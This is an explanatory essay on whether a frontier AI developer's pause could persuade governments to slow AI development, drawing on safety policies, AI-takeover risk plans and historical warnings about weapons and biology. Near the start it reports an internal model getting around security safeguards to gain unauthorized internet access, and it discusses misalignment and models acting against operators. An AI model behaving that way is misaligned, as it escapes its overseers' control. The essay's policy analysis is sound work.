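# Using a paused frontier model's capabilities to persuade governments toward a wider slowdown

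## What the proposal is and where it comes from

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build such models, and the lead of the company in front is the number of months its nearest competitor would need to match its best model. One proposal for reducing the dangers of AI is for that company to use those months for a pause, in which it stops training more capable models shortly before reaching a level it considers dangerous. It would keep studying and using the models it already has, and show governments what those models can do, in the hope that the evidence will persuade them to slow the whole field.

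A pause here means that a developer chooses to stop training more capable models. A wider slowdown is slower capability progress across several companies or countries, by rule or by agreement. The proposal involves governments because a company that pauses cannot bring about a wider slowdown by itself. Governments would not have to order a complete stop. Much of the debate in 2026 has been about pacing, which means limiting the speed of capability progress without stopping it.

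Officials or their experts would receive the evidence through demonstrations of what a model can do or tends to do. Capability evidence is evidence that a model can do something dangerous when directed to, such as helping a person with an undergraduate science degree work toward a biological weapon. Propensity evidence is evidence that a model tends to do something dangerous without being asked. Lotz (2026) reported an example in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*: in 2026, an internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. With both kinds of evidence, people would use the model's behavior to persuade officials. An independent evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its claims, can repeat the work. An embedded evaluator does so with ongoing, employee-like access inside the company.

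### Why stop while others continue

The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risk, suggest what a dangerous level might be. One threshold concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, or was expected to, and automated research plausibly explained much of the doubling. Beyond that point each model helps to build the next, and other dangerous capabilities could follow very quickly. A developer that stops just short of the threshold can use its lead of some months to work on safeguards, instead of using it up by training straight through.

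Anthropic argues in the same policy that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its promise is therefore conditional. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

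The proposal rests on the hope that a lead of a few months is long enough to change what governments do, though it may well be too short to make a dangerous model safe.

### Five links

For a pause to end in a wider slowdown, five things have to happen.

1. Evidence exists: the developer's models can do something, or tend to do something, that competent outsiders would accept as a serious danger.
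2. Officials believe it, although the company presenting it has money at stake.
3. Officials want to act, at some cost to other things they care about.
4. Officials have the power to act, through a law or an agency that can affect how companies train models.
5. The rules reach the rivals, including those in other countries.

The chain holds only if all five links hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each link holds with probability 0.8 once the earlier ones have held. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 0.7 per link, the figure is 17%. The first link, the demonstration, is the part a developer's engineers know how to improve, but making it certain raises the 33% only to 41%. The response time, from the first serious warning to a government measure that changes what developers do, also has to fit within the developer's lead, or within however long the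 developer can bear to fall behind.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current policy, describes a "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot yet show convincingly that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized controlled trial and other work, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to stay in this zone for a long time, and thinks most people would see a company that slowed down alone there as crying wolf.

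Karnofsky reports from policy discussions that officials care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without unduly hurting the industry's progress and speed, so they will be hard to persuade to slow it down. As for rivals, Anthropic said in June 2026 that a real pause would require several major companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

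### From raising the alarm to falling behind on purpose

The idea that an AI developer might exist partly to warn the world predates the models now at issue. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three scenarios, based on how hard safety turns out to be. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and in the intermediate one, safety requires a lot of scientific work but is achievable. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's role would be to gather evidence that safety techniques fail and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. For a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the company described directing collective effort toward safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime.

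The same document gave a reason for building models that might be dangerous. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic wrote, someone has to develop compelling evidence of that, and it expected this to be possible only with large models. It also conceded that the worst cases might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A developer that stops before its models become dangerous may therefore miss the best evidence of the danger.

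Later in 2023 Anthropic went further and promised to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first version of its scaling policy, the company would halt development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relayed an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Karnofsky gives another reason. Declaring a model dangerous would have obliged the company to stop, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that it was not dangerous, though he does not think they made unreasonable calls. A binding promise to pause on bad news gives a developer a motive not to find any, and the proposal depends on a developer that looks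 for it. Karnofsky still allows that pausing to raise the alarm may one day be the best option, depending on the evidence and the politics, but he rejects committing to it in advance.

In January 2025, between the pledge and its withdrawal, the safety researcher Josh Clymer published *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, which sets out how such a pause might fit into a company's wider strategy. It is an informal plan for a fictional developer, "Magma", whose only aim is to prevent AI systems, or people using them, from overthrowing democratic governments. The plan ends in one of three ways. Magma may build AI researchers trustworthy enough to take over from its human staff. It may join a coordinated pause of more than about four months, which Clymer calls the most preferred outcome if Magma can get it. Or, as a last resort, it may slow down alone and let others overtake it, which Clymer calls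 "self-destruction".

Self-destruction frees staff and computing power for safety work. It is also a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere party would be unwilling to do it. Clymer's concern is that without the pause, officials might see a second-place company's pleas as an attempt to slow the leader and catch up.

Clymer's advice on who should do this does not fit the proposal neatly. If a coordinated pause is plausible, Magma should always choose it. If not, Magma should carry on and automate its research as long as competitors are unlikely to overtake it decisively, because it can still do useful safety work at the front and can always stop later. It should let itself be overtaken only if it is already falling behind. Clymer holds these last two rules weakly. His advice to stop alone is therefore mostly for laggards, whereas the proposal is for the leader to stop.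 A leader does have the advantage that its stopping would be hard to ignore. One commenter on the plan guessed there was perhaps a 15% chance that the major players would listen if the leading company shut down and had demonstrations to show them, and expected them to ignore a company further back. But leaders are especially open to the suspicion that they want regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the regulated companies, for instance by shutting out competitors.

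Clymer would have Magma advance at nearly full speed until AI makes its software research about three times faster. He argues that slowing earlier would probably not lead others to slow, because political will is low, and that better models make more compelling demonstrations. After that point the case for slowing is stronger, partly because even more capable models would not make the demonstrations much more convincing. If he is right, a developer near the dangerous level already has most of the persuasive material it will ever get.

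### How much time each kind of action buys

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) orders four plans by how much political will each one needs. The plans address misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend.

| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
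| B | The US government, securing a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, spending its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly not interested | A limited share of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Next to nothing |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgments and nobody can check them against a record, but the differences in time between the plans would still be large even if the estimates were well off. If we compare the short ends of the ranges with each other, and then the long ends, moving from Plan C to Plan B multiplies the time available by four to six, and moving from Plan C to Plan A multiplies it by at least thirteen.

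A developer that pauses on its own is in Plan C, and the proposal is to use the months this provides to try to reach Plan B or Plan A. A crude calculation shows why this is attractive. If a company with a six-month lead gives up one month of safety work to brief governments, it gains time on average as long as the effort has more than about a 6% chance of adding eighteen months. The illustrative chains above gave higher chances than that. But the calculation omits the larger risk that a failed pause may hand the lead to a less careful developer. Greenblatt himself concluded that effort should go mainly into making Plans C and D work better, and that company staff and leadership are the people who matter most.

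In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecast *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of the most ambitious form of slowdown. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, described its core in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* as a verified deal between the two countries to slow down and be very open about what each is building.

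Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on the scenario, also wrote a companion alignment roadmap, which they describe as a rough draft. It covers a worse situation, in which there is no such deal and a responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months. By default, the company pauses once its models are capable enough to automate AI research and continuing safety work. It uses most of its lead during this pause, keeping some in reserve, to make those models trustworthy enough to take over the work. The pause is primarily for research, and it comes late because the two accept some risk of losing control earlier in exchange for more time once models reach that level.

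They include persuasion under "buying time", which they treat as a priority throughout and especially around the pause. Buying time means using AI labor to get more time for safety work, whether by making governments more willing to accept the sacrifices of delay, by reducing those sacrifices, or by gaining lead directly. Their list of ways to do this includes demonstrating risks and capabilities, developing technology to verify international agreements, doing military research and speeding up industrial growth. Demonstrations help with the second and third links of the chain, belief and the wish to act, and verification helps with the fifth. A company that offers both can better answer an official who asks what good a rule would do if China ignored it.

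The roadmap also includes the option of letting competitors overtake the company, under the name "self-immolation", a term Clymer had credited to Greenblatt. The company would put all its resources into safety, hope to pass the results to whoever moves ahead, and send governments and competitors a costly signal. One objection in the roadmap is that competitors might not apply the techniques properly, but it also includes a warning that this is a convenient belief for a leading company. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would push hard against the option and that it is quite unlikely to be politically feasible inside a company. They also find it plausible that the option will look obviously right in hindsight.

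### What developers did in 2026

No developer has yet carried out the full proposal, but the events of 2026 are partial versions of it. In June, Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026). *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, 2026) reported that major developers backed a call in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the pace.

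Two companies then delayed training. OpenAI delayed its most powerful models in September, after the incident with the internal model, and on November 30 Anthropic said it had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Lotz notes that both companies acknowledge the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. The delay is a change for Anthropic, which had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier, arguing that competitors would not wait.

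These are real delays by frontier companies, and they may well help the companies' credibility in Washington. But both companies delayed for their own safety and security. Neither delay, as Lotz describes them, depends on anything a government does, and Anthropic's could end in January even if no official has changed course. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. That would reach some of the rivals without government action, if they agreed, though Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult.

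## Earlier warnings from insiders, and what governments did

No one has tried the full proposal, so there is no direct record of how governments respond to it. The closest substitute is the history of other technologies, in which people recognized a danger before officials did and told a government about it. Seven such cases are documented well enough to compare. Three concern the atomic bomb, three biology and one computer networks.

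In each case, the date when the government first acted is easy to confuse with the date when it did something large enough to change what people were building or studying. In the American bomb program, those dates were more than two years apart.

### The physicists who asked for a bomb program

In January 1939 physicists confirmed fission, in which uranium atoms split and release large amounts of energy. Two months later George Pegram, a dean at Columbia University, arranged for his colleague Enrico Fermi to brief the US Navy. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the atomic bomb project, reports that the Navy only expressed interest and asked the physicists to keep it informed.

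Fermi spoke for a little over an hour on March 17 and left feeling that he had achieved little, but Ahern (2003), an archivist who traced the Navy's own nuclear research, found that the talk led to research funding. The audience included Ross Gunn of the Naval Research Laboratory, who became the first official to act on a warning about the bomb. His division had already spent years looking for a way to drive submarines underwater without a supply of oxygen. Three days after the talk, Gunn and the laboratory's director asked an admiral for $1,500 for research on submarine propulsion, and got it. Though the money was for propulsion, Gunn expected that anyone who solved the power problem would get the bomb with little extra work.

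The evidence at this point was thin, and the physicists did not overstate it. Pegram doubted that the idea would work but thought the Navy should not ignore it. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (1999).

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, was more worried. He and several other refugee physicists feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and they had little to gain beyond research money and safety from Hitler. With Szilard's help, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, that he believed Germany was supporting the research, and that the United States should do the same. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, more than two months passed before Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, could present the letter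 in person. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the money, but he changed his mind over breakfast the next day and had set up a committee by October 19.

The committee's first report, on November 1, named an atomic bomb as a possibility. Smyth lists the tiny sums that followed. The Army and Navy had supplied $6,000 by February 1940, and the scientists had spent about $3,200 of it when a first contract for $40,000 took effect that November. Szilard later recalled that one committee meeting took place only because Einstein had warned that Szilard would otherwise publish his findings. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars. The decision to enlarge the work came in December 1941, about 28 months after Einstein's letter.

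In the spring of 1939, the same group of refugees also tried to slow the spread of the science by asking physicists in several countries to stop publishing on fission. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, apparently because one American letter had already gone to a journal, and papers kept appearing for about another year. A voluntary screening system for American journals, which began in 1940, worked very well, but it needed the cooperation of scientists in only one country.

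### A faster answer in Britain

British officials were skeptical at first. Henry Tizard, a leading government scientist, put the odds against an atomic bomb at 100,000 to one. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham barred from secret radar work as enemy aliens, wrote a short memorandum that changed the official view. They calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than others had assumed, if someone could separate out the rare form that splits most readily.

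In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) acknowledged that they had no direct experiments and that the one real uncertainty was the minimum amount of uranium needed for a bomb. They said that separating a small sample would settle the question, and that less conclusive tests could begin at once. They thought the likely civilian deaths might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. But since they saw no defense except the threat of retaliation, they urged the government to start production as soon as possible. They had no information that Germany was working on such a weapon and knew only that all the theory was in print.

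The government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, which first met in April, within weeks of the memorandum. In *The British Mission*, Fakley calls this surprisingly rapid, given how doubtful officials had been. By the end of July 1941 the committee had reported that a bomb was feasible. Churchill decided to go ahead that summer, after much unofficial lobbying but before the formal recommendation reached him. His decision came about 17 months after the memorandum.

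Britain acted faster than the United States, probably in large part because it was already at war. The quality of the two warnings may also have contributed. Einstein told Roosevelt that a bomb was conceivable, while Frisch and Peierls gave British officials an estimate, the main reason it might be wrong, and the next experiment to fund.

Smyth writes that the Americans then decided to enlarge the work because of British reports, a series of reviews by the National Academy of Sciences and steady urging from physicists. He also writes that the Academy's reviewers had not seen the British report and that the two assessments were therefore independent, but Fakley writes that the reviewers had copies. If Fakley is right, the agreement between the two countries' experts was weaker evidence than it seemed to the officials who relied on it.

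### Bohr asks the leaders to use their lead

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the request that most resembles the one a paused AI developer would make. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, learned how far the Anglo-American atomic bomb project had come, and concluded that it would lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union after the war. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Stalin about international control before the bomb was ready.

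Bohr set out the argument in a July 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt, which he later quoted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He argued that any temporary advantage, however great, might matter less than a permanent threat to everyone's security. An agreement would require great openness about industry and military preparations, and the powers could be sure of each other's sincerity only when they discussed what each would concede. He thought the side that had been lucky enough to get ahead should make the first approach, and make it soon. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he warned that if the leading side waited until preparations for a competition were far advanced, its offer might look like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept.

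Bohr failed even though he had no company of his own, wasn't seeking a post, and had the best evidence of anyone in the three bomb cases. By 1944 he could point to enormous factories that both leaders were already paying for.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, told the story in a 1964 essay in The New York Review of Books. Early in 1944 Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt, who sent back encouragement for Bohr to take to London. The meeting with Churchill went badly. Churchill's scientific adviser had not prepared him, the two men bickered, and Bohr could hardly get a word in. A few days later Bohr tried to repair the damage in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), assuring the prime minister that he had never meant to comment on how the statesmen had arranged the project, and that the responsibility was theirs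 alone. In August Bohr had a long talk with Roosevelt and came away greatly encouraged.

In September Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and turned Bohr down. In a note they initialed there, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project). They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Oppenheimer thought they had totally misunderstood Bohr, who had proposed approaching Stalin privately and making no public announcement until the powers had reached an understanding.

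A clearer briefing might have spared Bohr the suspicion, but it probably would not have changed the decision. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* shows that Churchill already wanted a joint monopoly to secure the peace after the war. In August 1943, before Bohr reached England, the British and American governments agreed not to share information about the bomb with anyone else unless both consented.

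Officials also disagreed about how long the American lead would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, so they favored international control with free inspection. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought it would take twenty years and expected a long military and diplomatic advantage. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. An official who believes the lead is long has less reason to bargain with it, so a developer that impresses a government with the size of its lead may weaken its own case for an early agreement.

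Bohr's memoranda reached the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, after Roosevelt died in April 1945, and a committee of senior officials recommended telling the Soviets about the bomb and perhaps suggesting talks about its future. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman mentioned a new weapon of unusual force to Stalin but did not suggest talks. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies.

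### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defensive research. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had argued for this for years, organizing a petition to the previous president and testifying before Congress. He also knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) reports that Meselson gave Kissinger studies showing that the weapons carried high risks and had limited military use. Meselson had no demonstration to offer, but he did not need one because the government had made the weapons itself.

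Other scientists gave the same advice. Joseph Slater, president of the Salk Institute, wrote to Kissinger in August about a meeting of 29 people, including biologists, lawyers and disarmament experts, and said Kissinger knew most of them well (Slater 1969). The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using such weapons in war, that circulated privately in September. A panel of scientists had recommended that summer that the United States renounce the weapons and destroy its stocks, and in October the president's science adviser wrote to Kissinger that he agreed.

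When all of this reached the government, it was already reconsidering its policy. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, had asked for a review on April 30 because he expected growing public criticism, and Kissinger ordered one in May. The decision came just under seven months after Laird's request. Laird supported keeping only a defensive program, so the department that owned the weapons was willing to give them up. Nixon also wanted credit for the decision. Wampler describes how Nixon announced it at the Army's biological research center to get the most favorable publicity, and had Kissinger tell the White House staff the next day that Nixon's predecessor could not have done it.

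The biological weapons that the United States gave up seem to have worked. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that Nixon ended the program just when it had reached fruition after 25 years of effort. But a country with nuclear weapons could do without biological ones, and it had reason to fear that poorer countries might copy a cheap way of killing large numbers of people.

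Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons did not lead the Soviet Union to give up its own. The Central Intelligence Agency violated his order by keeping a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. The stock came to light in 1975. Soviet officials suspected that the Americans had never really stopped, and the Soviet program continued. In 1979 it caused the deadliest accident in any Cold War biological weapons program, an anthrax release at Sverdlovsk.

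### Two pauses by biologists

The two remaining cases from biology involve an actual pause. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, to set up a committee and write guidelines. Several signers did this kind of work themselves. They admitted that the danger was only a possible one and that they had very little experimental data. If they gained anything, it was the chance to shape the rules before someone less friendly to the research did.

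NIH had its committee by October. Scientists from many countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions proportionate to the risk. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. They prohibited a few kinds of experiment and allowed the rest under graded safety conditions, and they were binding on laboratories that took NIH money. Congress considered several bills to cover private companies as well but passed none. As years went by without an accident, NIH relaxed the guidelines.

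Influenza researchers paused in January 2012 under more pressure. Two groups, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, had shown that H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. In December 2011 a US advisory board had asked the journals to leave out details that could help someone repeat the work. The leaders of both groups then joined other flu scientists in announcing a 60-day pause, saying they wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments discuss it. The scientists who paused had the future of their own line of work at stake.

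In March 2012, about ten weeks after the pause began, the US government published a policy that required agencies to review the research they funded on a list of dangerous agents, including this virus. But the advisory board had been working on the problem for years and had recommended this kind of oversight in 2007. The pause was planned for 60 days and lasted a year. When the scientists ended it in January 2013, they said that work should not restart in countries that had yet to decide on the conditions for it, and they named the United States as one. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued its criteria for funding the experiments the next month. Of the seven cases, this one comes closest to a pause that waits for a government to act. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding some of this research, and it lifted that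 halt in 2017.

### An exercise against the Pentagon's own networks

In June 1997 the US military ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which a National Security Agency (NSA) team played hostile hackers using only publicly available techniques. The team got into important military networks, and many of the people running them did not notice. This is the purest demonstration of the seven cases, because officials saw their own government's staff break into their systems. However, the NSA had an interest in the result, since it wanted a larger role in protecting networks.

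Policy still took time to change. In May 1998, eleven months after the exercise, President Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure, but it came mainly from a separate commission he had appointed in 1996. The Pentagon's first joint unit for defending its networks began work that December. By then real intruders had also broken into military computers, in February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Officials at first suspected a foreign state, then traced the attack to teenagers. The effect of the exercise is hard to separate from the effect of that scare. Within a few years the defensive unit had also become responsible for attacking other countries' networks.

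### The cases side by side

In the table, the time to a major measure runs from the first clear warning, with two exceptions. For biological weapons, it runs from Laird's request for a review, and for H5N1, it runs from the start of the pause.

| Case | What the warners stood to gain | Evidence | First government act | Time to a major measure | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, US, 1939 | Safety from a German bomb, some research money | Early experiments and theory | $1,500 from the Navy after 3 days, a committee about 2½ months after Einstein's letter | About 28 months from the letter | Built |
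| Atomic bomb, Britain, 1940 | Safety from a German bomb | A calculation | A committee within weeks | About 17 months | Built |
| Bohr, 1944 | Nothing material | A project near completion | A refusal, and enquiries into Bohr | None | Kept building in secret |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The success of a long campaign | Studies of risk and military use | A policy review | 7 months | Renounced, except for defense |
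| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A say in the rules, at the cost of some experiments | A judgment about possible risks | An NIH committee within 3 months | 23 months | Set conditions |
| H5N1 flu, 2012 | The future of their own research | Completed experiments | A request to withhold details, before the pause | 10 weeks | Set conditions |
| Eligible Receiver, 1997 | A larger role for the NSA | Live break-ins | A directive after 11 months, mostly from other work | 18 months | Defended itself, later added attack |

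### Do warnings start programs to build?

In six of the seven cases, the government eventually moved in roughly the direction the insiders wanted, including all three cases in which it restrained itself. Some people worry that warning a government about a powerful weapon mainly makes it want one, and they usually cite the bomb cases, which are alarming taken alone. But the insiders of 1939 and 1940 were asking for a bomb program, or at least for the research that would lead to one, and they got it, slowly in one country and quickly in the other.

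Bohr was the exception. He asked two leaders to bargain with an advantage that they expected to be decisive against a future rival, and they believed him about how powerful the weapon would be. The first two of the five links held, but the third broke. Better evidence of the bomb's power would not have helped, because that power was why the leaders wanted to keep the bomb to themselves. A developer that asks Washington to slow American AI, when officials expect AI to decide the competition with China, is making a request much more like Bohr's than Berg's.

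The government accepted limits on biological weapons when it saw little use for them, at least in the sense that the armed forces could manage without them. But everybody involved expected recombinant DNA to be enormously useful, and many thought the flu research would help to prepare for a pandemic. The government let both kinds of research continue under conditions, which it could impose easily because it was paying for much of the work and could attach terms to the money without waiting for a new law. Private companies pay for most frontier AI training, so this option is largely unavailable, and the failed bills of the 1970s suggest how hard it can be to pass a law instead.

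The cases support a narrower conclusion than either slogan. States gave up a weapon entirely when their own militaries could spare it. They set conditions on useful research when they controlled the funding and did not see themselves in a race. No state in the seven cases held back from something it expected to be decisive against a rival. Seven cases are too few to show that this never happens, and nuclear treaties in later decades did limit weapons that both superpowers valued highly, but only after both sides had spent years building them.

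This bears on which evidence a paused developer should show. Evidence of a model's capabilities can easily make officials want the model. A demonstration that it can break into well-defended networks shows a defense ministry both a danger and a tool, and the history of the unit that followed Eligible Receiver suggests that officials notice both. Evidence of a model's propensity to act against its operator's wishes is harder to see as a reason to want it, since that propensity makes it a worse weapon. Such evidence is also closer to Nixon's reason for renouncing biological weapons, whose consequences he called "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". An official could still answer that engineers can fix misbehavior, and that the first country to fix it will have the better weapon. Meselson's argument, which combined high risk with limited use, is therefore a better template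 than a warning about risk alone, though limited use will be much harder to argue for AI.

### The missing warnings

Six out of seven is not a reliable success rate, because people write histories of warnings that led somewhere, and a private warning that an aide turned away may leave no trace. Even Bohr's rejection nearly dropped out of the record. Roosevelt didn't show the Hyde Park note to any of his advisers, and after his death American officials had to ask the British for a copy. The State Department's published text, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, has a row of dots in place of the clause about Bohr. Bush and Conant wrote their own proposal for international control in 1944, and nobody passed it on to the president. If failures involving some of the best-connected scientists in the world could be this obscure, there must be many more by people no historian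 has heard of.

The bias can also run the other way. The list would miss any warning that led a government to start a weapons program that stayed secret, so the seven cases may understate how often warnings lead governments to build weapons. Successes are not well documented either. Wampler remarks that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the 1969 decision in his memoirs. Almost nobody collects the false alarms that officials were right to ignore, and an official who has heard several will reasonably be more skeptical of a new warning than these cases suggest.

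The other large gap is that none of the seven insiders was a company with a product. The flu researchers and the NSA came closest, since both had something to protect or gain. The best-known case of a company warning against its own product, or at least accepting limits on it, is DuPont and the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. DuPont's motives were much more mixed than Berg's. A company that pauses may give up far more than a biologist who postpones some experiments, which would make its warning more credible. But it would also gain far more from rules that bound its competitors.

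Bohr came under suspicion even though he had nothing to sell. In the spring of 1944 he had received a letter from Pyotr Kapitza, a Soviet physicist and old acquaintance, inviting him to work in Russia. He sent a friendly reply saying he had other plans. He later suggested in a note to Roosevelt that scientists who trusted one another across borders might help prepare the ground for an agreement. Oppenheimer thought the note may have had unhappy consequences. AI developers who hoped for a slowdown on both sides would need to keep in touch with Chinese researchers, and could easily come under the same suspicion.

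A company also controls the evidence in a way these scientists did not. Any competent physicist could check the reasoning of Frisch and Peierls, and the American government could ask the National Academy for three more opinions. The Pentagon owned the networks that the NSA broke into. A frontier model belongs to its developer, and outsiders can examine it only as far as the developer or a law allows.

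## Producing the evidence and having outsiders check it

During a pause, a developer still has its best models, staff who know how to test them, and the computing power it would otherwise use for training. It can use these to produce evidence of dangerous skills, of harmful behavior that nobody asked for, or of how much AI is speeding up AI development. If it shows officials the wrong kind of evidence, they may adopt a sensible measure that does nothing to slow the field.

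### What each kind of evidence argues for

If officials learn that a model can break into well-defended networks, they will want to control who can use it, protect it from theft and warn the owners of networks. None of these measures requires anyone to stop training, and the same is true of the response to a model that can help with biological weapons.

Capability evidence supports a slowdown only if restrictions on access will soon fail, and there is some reason to think they will. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If network owners need longer than the current gap to repair their systems, restricting access to the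 leading models gives them too little time. A hacking test does not measure how fast defenders work, so a developer would have to show that separately.

Restricting access helps much less when a model does dangerous things without being asked, because the company's own staff still use it every day. If AI is speeding up AI research, each new model also arrives sooner, which leaves less time to find and fix its faults. Both are reasons to slow development itself, and they are more persuasive together, since an official can counter either one alone.

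| Evidence | Most direct response | An official's likely reply to a request for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous skills | Restrict access, secure the model, strengthen defenses | We should keep it locked up and use it ourselves |
| Harmful conduct nobody asked for | Closer oversight, and slower development if the faults persist | Engineers will fix it |
| A speed-up of AI research | Limits on the pace of progress | Faster progress keeps us ahead of China |

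### Demonstrations of skill

The best-known early demonstration to officials took place at the White House in the spring of 2023. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small box of test tubes to a briefing there. The tubes held ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had told him what he needed. Casagrande also worked with Anthropic, whose outside specialists spent more than 150 hours around that time testing what its model Claude would tell a would-be bioterrorist.

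The box was memorable but weak as evidence. It showed that an expert could get a list from a chatbot and obtain the items on it, but not that someone without his training could do the same, or that the chatbot was more useful than a search engine. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, later compared attack plans from teams with and without chatbots. It reported in January 2024 that the plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were.

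In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It told agencies to arrange screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and it set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Many other people had been warning officials about the same danger, so nobody can say how much Casagrande's briefing contributed to these measures. The measures dealt with materials and information, as one would expect when the evidence was about a skill, and did not slow AI development. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

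The AI Security Institute published a much stronger demonstration on December 1, 2026. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether a model could find its own way through a properly defended system. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. Faisal reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026) that experts spent five months building it, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and that the institute expected it to hold for some time.

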